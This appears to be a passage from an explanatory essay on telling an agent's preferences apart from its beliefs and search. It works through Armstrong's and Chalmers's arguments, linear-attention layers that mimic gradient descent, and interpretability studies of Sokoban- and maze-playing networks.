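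A commenter replied that boundaries add very little to a description and usually make the whole shorter, just as a program made of reusable parts is shorter than one full of copied code. In ice hockey, for example, the teams switch ends for the second period. If a description of the game separates what each team wants from how it plays, a single change to which goal each team wants to score in accounts for what everyone does next. Without that separation, the description would have to explain every pass and shot again.

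Armstrong answered that the division that shortens a description most might not be the one that separates preferences from everything else. He also thought that a division may seem simple to us because we already have a theory of how minds work, and that it is worth investigating empirically whether the division would also be simple for an algorithm.

The hockey example is a good argument for keeping L separate from K, since one change to L redirects the robot on every map. But it doesn't show which of them to label "preferences", and a team that wants to concede goals and is bad at it can switch ends just as easily.

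### Three rules for placing "preferences"

Armstrong proposes adding *structural assumptions*, which define each label more fully. One is that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that observations affect preferences less. This rules out the swapped labelling if the depot sends a new map every hour and changes the points once a year.

But some beliefs hardly ever change. Ruth has known how a bishop moves since she was a child, while her desire for food comes and goes several times a day. Armstrong points out in his first essay that we could describe hunger either as changing her preference for eating or as triggering a constant preference for eating when hungry. Under the second description, her preference stays the same and her knowledge of her body changes. Speed of change is therefore a useful clue, but it can depend on how we describe the preference. If a dispatcher switched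 the robot's points between "urgent" and "economy" settings every ten minutes, the clue would lead us to the wrong part.

Another rule is that preferences affect a choice only through the ranking of candidates. L satisfies this rule, but so does K, because a longer road also affects the robot's choice only by lowering a plan's total. The rule also seems too strict for people. Someone who loves chocolate ranks chocolate shops highly and also notices more of them, which changes the list of candidates.

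The rule is more useful for identifying systems to which the label doesn't apply. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an agent starts by pressing button 0 and switches between buttons 0 and 1 each time an observer presses button X. Although this is the agent's complete algorithm, Armstrong finds three plausible rewards for it. The agent may want to press button 0, in which case X is a kind of coercive brain surgery. It may want to press button 1, in which case X frees it from an annoying obligation. Or X may change which button it enjoys pressing.

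A reader answered that none of these is right, because the agent has no more preferences than a pen with a retractable tip. The reader thought that, apart from moral questions, a reward function applies only to a system that predicts the consequences of its actions and tries to pick the one that scores highest, as a chess computer does. Armstrong objected that many human values resemble the button-presser, since they shift under influences that may or may not be relevant to what we value, but he said his own solution would use the reader's criterion.

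Even a chess computer can be hard to interpret. Another reader imagined one whose goals include keeping its bishops, and Armstrong asked how we could distinguish it from one whose only goal is to win but which overvalues bishops. We could look for a separate estimate of its chance of winning. If raising the value of bishops changes that estimate, the value is probably part of a prediction. If the estimate stays the same and the computer protects its bishops anyway, keeping them seems to be a goal in itself. A program that adds everything into one number might have no separate estimate to check.

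*Anchoring vs Taste* applies a related test to a person whose assessment of some chocolate depends both on whether it contains nuts and on whether chocolate sells for £0.01 or £100 in a film. One internal part passes a list of relevant variables to the part that makes the assessment. The nuts are on the list, so the person's response to them probably reflects a preference. The film price affects the assessment without being on the list, so anchoring counts as a bias. The essay then describes a non-human agent that behaves identically but has the film price on its list and not the nuts. For this agent, the test classifies the response to the price as a preference and the response to the nuts as a bias. The test therefore depends on knowledge of the algorithm as well as behaviour, and somebody still has to justify treating the list as the route that preferences take.

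A stricter rule requires that replacing the preferences redirect the system but leave its predictions accurate. If we change the 10 in L to −10, the robot starts avoiding deliveries, but K still contains the right lengths. If we replace K with a map of another town, the robot's choices also change, but its information about the roads is wrong. The rule therefore excludes the swapped labels, as well as the labelling in which the preferences include the rest of the system, since replacing that box would also replace the map. When the selector includes everything, the part labelled "preferences" is just a wire, and swapping it for an identical wire does nothing.

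Even this rule does not exclude sign reversal. We can describe our change as making the robot dislike deliveries, or as making it like them while it continues to avoid whatever it likes. To exclude the second description, we have to assume that a system tends to choose what it prefers. To apply the rule, we also have to know which part of the system contains the predictions before we can check that they are still accurate.

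### What a state tracks and what it does

Chalmers describes two kinds of principle that can help find the predictions. *Information* principles are based on what causes a state or correlates with it, and *use* principles are based on what the state causes. He suggests, for example, that a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60° while having 70° as its goal. Inside the device, both could be plain numbers. If we hold a candle near the sensor, the first number rises and the second doesn't. If we turn the dial to 75, the second number rises and the room gets warmer as a result, even though that number wasn't tracking the room's temperature.

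In the robot, the 4 in part K tracks the length of a road, but the 10 in part L doesn't track anything about the roads. We can label K "beliefs" because of the information it carries, and then use the replacement test on L. The order matters because use principles often leave several interpretations open. Under a standard use principle, a system desires something, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. If we can choose its beliefs freely, a great many desires will satisfy this principle. Chalmers reports that neither information principles nor use principles seem sufficient alone, and that theories of mental content increasingly combine them.

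Some states act as both beliefs and preferences. Suppose the depot changes the 10 to 12 whenever customers start paying €12 for a delivery. The number now depends on payments, so it may be a belief about what deliveries earn, with money as the real goal. It may also be how much the robot values deliveries, which the depot sets by looking at the price. As with the shaped reward of 4 in the left-right choice, we could stop the payments, tell the program and see whether the number falls to zero. If it doesn't, we would have to check whether the program can use the news to change that number before concluding that it values deliveries themselves.

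Beliefs are often easier to check than goals. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to locate the pieces on a game board, because they can compare its answers with the actual board. Chalmers notes that it isn't obvious how to do the same for goals without independent information about what they are. Interventions help, since researchers can alter a state and see what the system pursues afterwards.

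### What if no part contains the preferences?

The replacement test looks for a part of the system, but a commenter on Armstrong's second essay pointed out that there may be no such part. An algorithm might have parameters a, b, c and d, while its preferences are some function f(a, b, c, d) that only onlookers calculate. "Preferences" would then be a way of interpreting the robot, and its programmer might have no use for the concept. One reply was that f is another labelled model, in the onlookers' heads. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting robots and people, but thought they might be a natural concept once carefully defined.

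Chalmers also holds that a system can have beliefs and desires without being built around them. He regards explanations that use beliefs and desires as one useful kind among several, and accepts that a description of the algorithm will often give better predictions.

A new version of the robot's program shows what such a summary can still do. It picks the plan that makes the most money, using four numbers. A customer pays €6 for a delivery, packaging costs €1, and each step costs €0.30 in electricity and €0.20 in wear on the tyres. A delivery therefore earns €5 before travel and each step costs €0.50, so the robot will take up to 10 extra steps to make a delivery, just like Program 1. No part of the code contains the number 10. An onlooker has to calculate it:

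(6 − 1) / (0.30 + 0.20) = 10

So there is no single part to replace, but we can still test the onlooker's formula by changing its inputs. If electricity rises to €0.80 per step, the formula gives 5 / 1.00 = 5, and the robot should stop making deliveries that take more than 5 extra steps. Someone who had written down its preference as "one delivery is worth 10 steps" would say that the preference had changed. Someone who had written "money" could have predicted the new limit before the robot set out, and would say that the robot had learned the new price of electricity while its preference stayed the same.

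## A transformer layer that fits a line to data

A language model given a few solved problems in its input can often solve the next one, although its weights (the numbers set during training) don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning. One explanation is that the network runs a small optimiser while it processes the input. If so, the optimiser should have a criterion, and the simplest case is small enough to work out by hand.

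Suppose the examples are the points (1, 2) and (2, 2), and the task is to fit a line through the origin, y = wx, and predict y at x = 3. A loss is a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Here it is half the sum of the squared errors:

L(w) = ½(w − 2)² + ½(2w − 2)²

Gradient descent lowers a loss in steps. It works out how steeply the loss changes at the current guess, multiplies this gradient by a step size and subtracts the result from the guess. The gradient of L is 5w − 6, so starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the first step gives

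w = 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6

The loss is lowest where the gradient is zero, at w = 6/5 = 1.2. This is the least-squares slope, and one step gets halfway to it.

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, takes in a row of tokens, each of which is a list of numbers. Its attention layers combine information from different tokens. For each token, an attention layer calculates how well it matches the others and adds up information from them in proportion to these match scores. Standard attention first turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, but *linear* attention skips this step.

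In the example, two tokens hold the points, and a third holds x = 3 and a blank for y. A linear attention layer can multiply the 3 by each example's x, which gives matches of 3 and 6, use them to weight the y values, and scale the total by 0.1:

0.1 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 2) = 1.8

A line with slope 0.6 makes the same prediction. The layer's output is what one step of gradient descent would give, although the layer never calculates a slope, a loss or a gradient. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) shows how to choose a linear attention layer's weights so that it gives the result of one such step on any set of examples, not just these two points.

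### Do trained transformers do this?

Training might not produce the layer described in the construction, so von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression problems, mostly with ten examples of ten input numbers each. Its predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient descent step with the best step size. Once they corrected for scale, its weights also matched those in the construction, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. With larger inputs than in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse together.

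Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They matched GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs to speed up the descent.

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained networks to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do, in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023). Single layers again learned one gradient step almost exactly. The evidence for deeper networks was less direct. It came partly from probes, which predicted the next item more accurately from later layers. The paper calls the squared error a "mesa-objective", a term from Hubinger and colleagues.

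Theory supports the single-layer result under some conditions. *Context Collapse* (2026), an overview, describes a proof by Ahn and colleagues that the best such layer takes one step of "preconditioned" gradient descent, which scales the step by different amounts in different directions. But Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent* that most such work assumes the true slopes average zero. If they average 3, for example, the layer no longer matches one gradient step. Xie and colleagues found that adding attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) doesn't remove the remaining error, which depends on the layer's starting guess for the answer.

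The evidence for ordinary language models was weaker from the start. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) found in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that untrained models scored about as high on similarity to gradient descent as trained ones, even though the untrained models couldn't learn in context. This is a serious problem for the similarity scores, but it doesn't affect the much more direct comparison of weights in the single layer.

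Later work has found several other mechanisms. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. Networks trained on data from few sources learned to recognise the source and recall its probabilities, while those trained on many sources used different internal circuits to look up what had followed the current state earlier in the sequence.

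Even line fitting doesn't always involve gradient descent. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, Hagiwara (2026) calls the evidence that training produces gradient descent "still unclear". The least-squares slope can be calculated exactly as the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. In a follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), Hagiwara showed that a two-layer network can do this division with layer normalisation, a standard operation that divides a token's numbers by their spread.

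Hagiwara then trained ten such networks to output the least-squares prediction. In two of them, the normalisation closely tracked the division by the variance, and a detailed analysis of one supported the exact formula. Most of the others were also accurate, so they may have used another method. The analysed network had an average squared error of 0.000058, and four well-tuned gradient steps had 0.000061, so accuracy alone would hardly distinguish the two methods. The network's two layers may have favoured the formula, since they leave little room for several gradient steps.

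*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) reports that transformers trained to write out intermediate guesses learned to take many gradient steps and reached almost zero error, while those without intermediate guesses couldn't. So training can produce gradient descent, and the single linear layer is still the clearest example.

### A second criterion for the same arithmetic

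Even if a layer certainly computes 0.6, squared error isn't the only criterion that fits. Consider the score

S(w) = 6w − 5w²

Its derivative, 6 − 10w, is zero at w = 0.6, so its maximum is at exactly that point. This calculation is also an illustration, and nobody trained the layer on S. But the same arithmetic takes one step towards the first criterion and fully achieves the second.

S is less arbitrary than it looks. Apart from a constant, the negative of the squared-error loss is 6w − 2.5w². S subtracts another 2.5w², which penalises steep slopes. Statisticians use this kind of penalty, in a method called ridge regression, to stop noisy data from producing extreme fits.

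Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) proves that any number of gradient steps from zero gives the exact solution to some penalised problem whose penalty depends on the steps taken. The penalty may differ between directions, which ordinary ridge regression doesn't allow. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018), Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani proved that, for infinitely small steps, early stopping has at most 1.69 times the expected error of ridge regression with a matching penalty.

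The same layer can be read in other ways. *Test-time regression* (2025) derives linear attention as a rough approximation to full least squares. In the example, full least squares divides 6 by 5, the sum of the squared inputs, whereas the layer divides 6 by a fixed 10. Von Oswald and colleagues also designed a layer that fully minimises a penalised squared error, and ordinary linear attention is the limiting case of that layer as the penalty grows.

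Changing the data doesn't help us choose between squared error and S. If p is the sum of each x times its y, the layer's slope is always 0.1p, which exactly maximizes S = pw − 5w². For example, doubling the inputs gives the points (2, 2) and (4, 2), and the layer's slope becomes 1.2. The least-squares slope is now 0.6, so the layer's slope is too steep by squared error, and its loss is 4, the same as for a slope of 0. But a slope of 1.2 still maximizes S, which is now 12w − 5w².

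The 2022 test with larger inputs therefore confirmed the layer's arithmetic, but it couldn't show whether the layer was failing to meet one criterion or meeting a different one.

### Repeating the layer

A search change does separate them. In the 2022 construction, the layer updates the examples as well as the prediction, by subtracting from each y the part that the line already explains. After the first pass, the points (1, 2) and (2, 2) become (1, 1.4) and (2, 0.8). A second pass does the same calculation on what is left and adds

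0.1 × (1 × 1.4 + 2 × 0.8) = 0.3

to the slope, for a total of 0.9. A third pass adds 0.15.

| Passes | Slope | Penalty c that makes this slope the maximum of 6w − cw² | Slope if the examples stay unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 3.33 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 2.86 | 1.8 |
| Many | approaches 1.2 | approaches 2.5 | grows without limit |

Under the squared-error description, each pass is another step of size 0.1 on the same loss. The rival description needs a new penalty at each depth, and it turns into squared error as the penalty approaches 2.5. If we keep the penalty at 5, S falls from 1.8 after one pass to 1.35 after two and about 0.79 after three, so the extra passes would make the layer's result worse by that score.

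The last column tests a third criterion, the correlation between predictions and targets. *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (2026) describes the basic linear attention update as a step towards a higher value of this correlation. In the example, the criterion is 6w, which has no maximum. The first step also gives 0.6, but the second gives 1.2, which happens to be the right slope, and the third overshoots. A layer that never subtracted anything from the examples would behave like this.

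von Oswald and colleagues ran this kind of test on their trained layer by applying it repeatedly. With the updates of both the layer and gradient descent scaled down by a factor of 0.75, the two losses fell identically.

### What does stability show?

Both squared error and the rival criterion can predict the slope after every pass, if the rival's penalty follows the formula c = 2.5/(1 − 0.5ᵏ) after k passes. Without this formula, we have to see the slope after the second pass before we can adjust the penalty to fit it, whereas squared error predicts that slope in advance. One could then argue that squared error is the layer's real criterion.

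But to find this formula, we have to work out where gradient descent on squared error goes, and the formula changes with the data. For the points (1, 2) and (3, 2), the first step lands on the least-squares slope of 0.8, and the penalty is 5 at every depth. In this respect the rival is rather like the 1-or-0 score that fits any policy.

However, whether a criterion is stable depends on what we hold fixed. Squared error is stable if the step size stays at 0.1. If the step size can vary, minimising (w − 1.2)⁴ gives the same slopes, as long as the step size quadruples on each pass. Doubling the squared error and halving the step size also gives the same slopes at every depth. Both alternatives still make 1.2 the best slope, so they matter less than S does.

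In ordinary use, a one-layer network runs its layer only once, so someone who needs to predict only that output has no reason to prefer squared error to S. Someone who wants a deeper network would probably train a new one instead of repeating the old layer, and trained deeper networks follow GD++, which still uses squared error but doesn't take plain gradient steps.

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*. They studied layers explicitly designed to take gradient steps on an inner loss as the input arrives. Adding steps to a trained model lowered this loss but made the model worse at its task. New models trained with the steps reversed, so that each step raised the loss, did about as well as the originals. A language model, for example, had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 16.19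 with the reversed steps and 16.43 with the normal ones. The rest of the network had apparently learned to use the reversed output.

In those models, the inner loss correctly described what the layer's steps did, but the network could do its job without a low inner loss. I think stability supports a similarly limited conclusion about the line-fitting layer. The layer's mechanism does correct for the error that remains. Squared error summarises this well and is also the simpler description, though simplicity was an unreliable guide to Ruth's preferences. None of this shows that a network containing the layer has low squared error as its goal.

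### A fitted line is not a plan

An obvious objection is that none of this is planning. The layer corrects a single guess rather than comparing candidates. It doesn't calculate the loss of any slope, and its output is a prediction that doesn't change the data. It probably wouldn't count as an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained networks a "toy model" of mesa-optimisation, and say that more work is needed outside their controlled setting.

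The network that Hagiwara analysed strengthens the objection. It seems to compute the least-squares line by division, without gradually improving a guess. Its answer minimises the squared error, but so would the same answer copied from a table.

The objection is right about goals. The layer doesn't act to bring about results, so studying it can't show us what a system would do to achieve a goal. But the layer does show something narrower about search. We can know every multiplication a system performs and still not know whether it partly optimized one criterion or fully optimized another. The same is true of any planner that stops early. If the delivery robot takes a mediocre route, it may have run out of time to find the best one, or it may have been searching for a mediocre one.

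Unlike the layer, a planner that compares candidates can provide evidence of which criterion it uses. Suppose a program considers slopes of 0, 0.6 and 1.2. If it uses squared error, it will calculate losses of 4, 1.3 and 0.4 and choose 1.2. If it uses S, it will calculate scores of 0, 1.8 and 0 and choose 0.6. Anyone who could find those numbers inside the program could tell which criterion it used without changing its search depth.

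## A neural network that learned to play Sokoban

One small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban contains numbers of roughly this kind. It forms possible routes for each box, and the stronger routes suppress the weaker ones, although nobody programmed it to search. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this process through the network's weights, so we can look for the network's criterion in its mechanism as well as in its behaviour.

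A Sokoban player walks around a walled floor and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner is stuck there and may make the level impossible to finish. Each training level had four boxes and four targets on a floor of 8 by 8 squares.

The network earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Finishing a level with four boxes in 40 steps therefore earns 4 + 10 − 4 = 10 points, while finishing it in 60 earns 8. We would expect a well-trained network to take short routes based on the reward alone, and this one usually does, but it's harder to say whether it picks them because they are short.

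The network follows a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory consists of 96 *channels*, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. To update a channel, the network combines the numbers on each square and its neighbours, using a small pattern of weights called a kernel. It applies the same kernel all over the board, so information mostly spreads one square at a time. The channels form three layers, which the network runs through three times before each move. A final stage then uses the memory to output a move and an estimate of the reward still to come.

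Training was model-free, so the network had no simulator to try out moves in. After two billion steps of practice, it solved 99.3% of ordinary levels, 76.6% of medium ones and 42.8% of hard ones. With six extra steps to think before its first move, it solved 81.3% of the medium levels and 49.7% of the hard ones.

The network also learned to gain computation time by making extra moves. Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban*, found that it often makes redundant moves at the start of a level, despite the penalty for each step, and makes fewer of them if it gets extra computation anyway. These moves can be worthwhile even with the penalty, though an onlooker might conclude that the penalty doesn't affect the network. Each step loses 0.1 points and finishing earns 10, so a redundant step raises the expected score if it increases the chance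 of finishing by more than one percentage point.

### Reading plans with probes

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues used probes to look for plans in a similar network. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both could also predict "never". Probes that read the network's memory did far better than probes that read the board itself. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

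The researchers counted a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. To test the influence, they built levels in which either the player or a box could take a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the network chose the short route. The researchers then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's memory for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to its memory for the start of the long route.

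The network finished by the long route in 90% to 99% of the levels with a choice of routes for the player, and in 56% to 81% of those with a choice of routes for a box, depending on which layer was edited. Random patterns of similar size succeeded at most 34% of the time.

The plans therefore influence the moves. But these edits provide little evidence about the criterion, because marking the short route "never" removes it as an option. Even a network whose criterion strongly favored short routes would take a long one if no other route remained.

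The evidence that the network evaluates plans came mostly from examples. In one example, the network first planned a promising route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. The network would do this whether its criterion was "any route that works" or "the shortest route that works".

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) had also found a plan that affects the network's moves, and could predict those moves about 50 steps ahead. They then examined the network's individual channels and kernels to find out how it makes such a plan.

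### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque and colleagues labelled 59 of the 96 channels *path channels*. In a channel for pushing boxes down, for example, strong activity on a square means the network plans to push a box down from there. The network represents a route as a series of such squares, each pointing to the next.

Some of these channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover steps 10 to 50. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the second push until the first is over, then passes it to a short-term channel.

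The network builds and selects routes as follows.

1. When a level appears, kernels start a trail at each box and another leading back from each target.
2. Other kernels extend the trails one square at a time. The kernels that continue straight have larger weights than those that turn, so a trail tends to turn only when it can't go on. Negative signals at walls, boxes and targets stop it from going too far.
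3. If a trail runs into a dead end, the wall produces strong negative activity. The same kernels carry this back along the trail and weaken it, which lets another branch take over.
4. Where two short-term directions compete on one square, each reduces the activity of the other until only one is left.

A made-up example shows how the last step turns a small lead into a decision. Suppose "down" starts at 1 and "right" at 0.8, and each update subtracts half of each value from the other. After one update, "down" is at 0.6 and "right" is at 0.3. After two, "down" is at 0.45 and "right" is at 0.

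Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two equally good routes, one down then right and the other right then down. The first soon suppressed the second. When they set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

The location of this activity therefore records the plan, and its strength helps determine whether the plan survives. Taufeeque and colleagues call the activity analogous to a value function because it combines positive and negative information along a route and determines which route is chosen. In the delivery robot's code, we could change the points without changing the list of plans. In this network, editing the plan is likely to change its score as well. When Bush and colleagues wrote "never" along the short route, they probably changed both the plan and its score.

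### Testing the path channels

To check that the network keeps its plans in the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues disabled the channels' long-term memory. At each step, they replaced the activity in those channels with what the network would compute from the previous screen alone, starting with a blank memory. This erased anything the network had built up over several steps and kept only what it could work out in one.

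Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The first group is larger, but doing it to only 37 path channels, picked at random, still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. Group size therefore explains only a small part of the result.

They also edited the channels in 10,000 game situations to see how often they could make the network take a different next move.

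| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next move to the output | 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Player-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box movement, using the group's earlier probe | 82.5% |
| Player movement, using the group's earlier probe | 20.7% |

The player-movement channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and their score was lower because the experiment also included moments when the player was pushing one. The labels worked better than the probes, especially for the player's movements. But a high score doesn't mean a channel contains the criterion, because the most successful edits were to channels that only pass on a decision the network has already made.

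Another edit came closer to changing a score. On a large level, a trail ran into a wall, and the negative activity there made the search backtrack to an earlier fork. When Taufeeque and colleagues made that activity positive, the network drew a route straight through the wall instead of backtracking.

They repeated this edit on cases from 512 levels in which a trail had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activity. With the sign reversed, the trail kept its strength in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term channels, where negative activity also has other uses.

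This is good evidence that the search selects for routes it registers as possible. But it doesn't show whether we should call the negative activity a belief that the wall is solid or a low score for walking into it, because the two have the same effect in ordinary play.

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar structure in four more networks, which they trained from different random starting points. Using an automatic method to label the channels, they found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each network, along with kernels that extend trails forwards and backwards. Most of the networks also had the clear pattern of mutual inhibition.

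### Thirteen squares against seven

The network usually prefers short routes, which can be explained without assuming that it measures length. If a trail grows from both ends by one square per update, a 7-square route joins up after about four updates and a 13-square route after about seven. The short route is completed first and then suppresses the longer, unfinished one.

To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues removed the short route's advantage. They built a level where a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7, and wrote both routes into the network's starting memory with the last two squares missing from each. Both routes reached the target, but the longer one got there with stronger activity, and the network kept it and deleted the shorter one.

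They then changed the starting memory so that the long route had three squares missing and the short one still had two. This time the network chose the short route.

| Possible criterion | Two squares missing from each | Three missing from the long route, two from the short |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest squares | 7-square route | 7-square route |
| Most squares | 13-square route | 13-square route |
| First to be completed | Tie | 7-square route |
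| What the network did | 13-square route | 7-square route |

The extra six squares would lower the training reward by at least 0.6 points, and a score that included this penalty would favour the short route in both tests. A preference for long routes does not fit the second result. "First to be completed" fits both results if something else can break a tie. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the tie-break to the kernels for going straight, which made the longer trail stronger when it reached the target.

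The score could still include a small length penalty that the difference in strength outweighed. But if that penalty is too small to make the network choose a route barely half as long as the alternative, it probably isn't the main reason the network usually takes short routes.

A more serious worry is that the experimenters wrote in most of both routes. On levels much larger than those used in training, activity fades as a route gets longer, and the plan stops after 10 to 15 squares. If a little of this fading also happens on ordinary levels, a long route drawn by the network would end up with weaker activity than a short one. This would act as a penalty for length, which the experimenters could have removed by writing in the routes. One could check this by letting the network draw both routes but delaying the short one until the long one had caught up.

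The fading also shows how hard it is to change only the search in this network. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the network's memory by 1.2. It could then solve one kind of zigzag level up to 25 by 25, where it had failed above 15 by 15. This seems to change the search, since the network can now plan further ahead, but it also strengthens the activity that ranks the routes, so it may change the score too.

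### Is finishing early part of the criterion?

We can describe the result of the path-length experiment in two ways. The criterion may be only that a route works, and the network picks short routes because its search completes them sooner. Or the criterion may also include how early the search completes a route.

Taufeeque and colleagues' wording supports both readings. In the main text, they write that the value in the path channels doesn't capture length at all, and that the preference for shorter paths is "purely in the LPE and TPE kernels", which extend trails straight ahead and around corners. On this reading, the preference is part of the search. But when they describe the experiment, they conclude that the network's "true value in this case" is to pick a valid plan that is closer to the target, which makes being nearly finished part of what the network values.

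The same question arose for the version of Program 2 that builds its plans one step at a time, and I think "search" is the better word here too. As far as the experiments show, the network compares activity, not the lengths of two routes or the times at which it completed them. A route that joins up first can begin suppressing the other before the other is complete.

The training setup gives some support to the other reading. When the network finds a route sooner, it can spend fewer steps pacing, and each of those steps lowers its reward by 0.1. Training could therefore favour early completion even between routes of equal length. This explains why the network might have learned to search quickly, but it could do so without using speed to rank the routes it finds.

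An experiment could help separate the two readings. Taufeeque and colleagues showed that cutting the connections between directions leaves both routes active. An experimenter could keep these connections cut until the network had completed both routes on its own and their activity had settled, and then restore them. If the route that finished first still won, even in levels where the other had the advantage of longer straight stretches, finishing early would give a route some lasting advantage in the activity. If the order made no difference, the usual preference for short routes would come from the timing of the search.

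The answer would affect how to improve the network. If timing is responsible, making the network complete every route before choosing could make it less likely to take the short one.

### The estimate that doesn't choose

Plan length does seem to affect the estimate of future reward that the network outputs with each move. This estimate is a critic's prediction. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) explains that such predictions help training to adjust the policy towards more rewarding actions. An accurate critic for Sokoban should give a lower estimate when the remaining plan is longer, because each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues think this network probably calculates the estimate by counting the active squares in its path channels.

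If they are right, someone looking for the network's goal could easily misidentify it. They might find the estimate, notice that it falls by about 0.1 for each extra step, and conclude that the network chooses the plan with the fewest steps. They would then have predicted the wrong route in the first path-length test.

The final stage outputs the estimate and the move separately. Deleting the estimate after training would not change the network's moves, but changing the path activity does change them. So the network may well represent the length of its plan without using that length to choose a plan.

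Taufeeque and colleagues' explanation of the critic is a conjecture, but the two-route level would be a good test of it. If the critic counts squares, its estimate should be roughly 0.6 lower when the network settles on the 13-square route than when it settles on the 7-square one. In taking the longer route, the network would then be choosing the one its critic rates lower.

Even an experiment that edits the path channels could be misleading. The critic reads those channels, so the edit would change both the critic's estimate and the next move. The estimate could then appear to drive the move, when both depend on the path activity. To tell the difference, the experimenter would have to change the estimate while keeping the path activity fixed.

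The same problem arises in language models. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that a probe can find information about the future in a model's activity without showing what the model uses that information for. It may be part of a plan or only help with the current prediction.

Evidence of use also seems harder to obtain than evidence of representation. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave groups of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it forms plans and how those plans guide its behaviour. They divided Bush and colleagues' results into 11 findings and withheld them from the agents, which recovered 75.8% on average. The agents did better on the probing results than on the editing results, and they missed that the network plans from both ends.

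The agents had no web access, but Bush and colleagues' paper may have been in the underlying models' training data. This probably doesn't explain much of the result, because other research systems built on the same models recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings, and almost all of those came from probing.

### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

Researchers had already redirected a game-playing network by editing its internal representation of a location. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini and colleagues studied a network that steers a mouse through mazes, often towards a piece of cheese. They suspected that several channels halfway through the network mainly recorded where the cheese was.

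The post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* describes a test of this that replaced the activity in those channels with activity from a different maze. The mouse behaved much as before when the cheese was in the same position in both mazes, but its behaviour changed significantly when the position differed.

This edit is more like giving someone a false map than giving them a new goal. The channels pass on the location of the cheese, and the rest of the network responds to it as usual. The experiment shows that the network uses the cheese's location, which is consistent with many evaluation criteria.

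The edits worked better in some places than in others. When the borrowed activity came from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually headed for the top right, where the goal had been historically. "Go to the cheese" therefore describes only part of what this network does, and "go to the top right" describes another part.

Whether the mouse went to the cheese depended on the length of the path, but a statistical analysis found that the straight-line distance also mattered, even when paths were equally long. A mouse that only wanted to save steps would ignore the straight-line distance, because it can't walk through walls. The network may give some weight to both distances, or it may register the cheese more strongly when the cheese is nearby. Moving the represented cheese changes both distances at once, so to learn more we would need mazes in which the two distances vary separately.

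### Does the network have an objective?

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their network settles whether mesa-optimisers that act in an environment exist, because they can point to both its internal planning process and its learned value function. They consider von Oswald and colleagues' line-fitting layers hardly agentic, because those layers only reduced a prediction error.

The group had already made a version of this claim in 2024, when *Pacing outside the box* presented the network as the clear example of a mesa-optimiser that researchers had lacked, largely because it played better with more computing time. That was rather weak evidence, since extra computation could also help a system that doesn't compare plans.

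*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a more modest example from an earlier project, a network that marks dead ends as negative until only the path between two points is left. The post calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is too limited to reveal much about more capable systems. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two points and there are no alternatives to rank.

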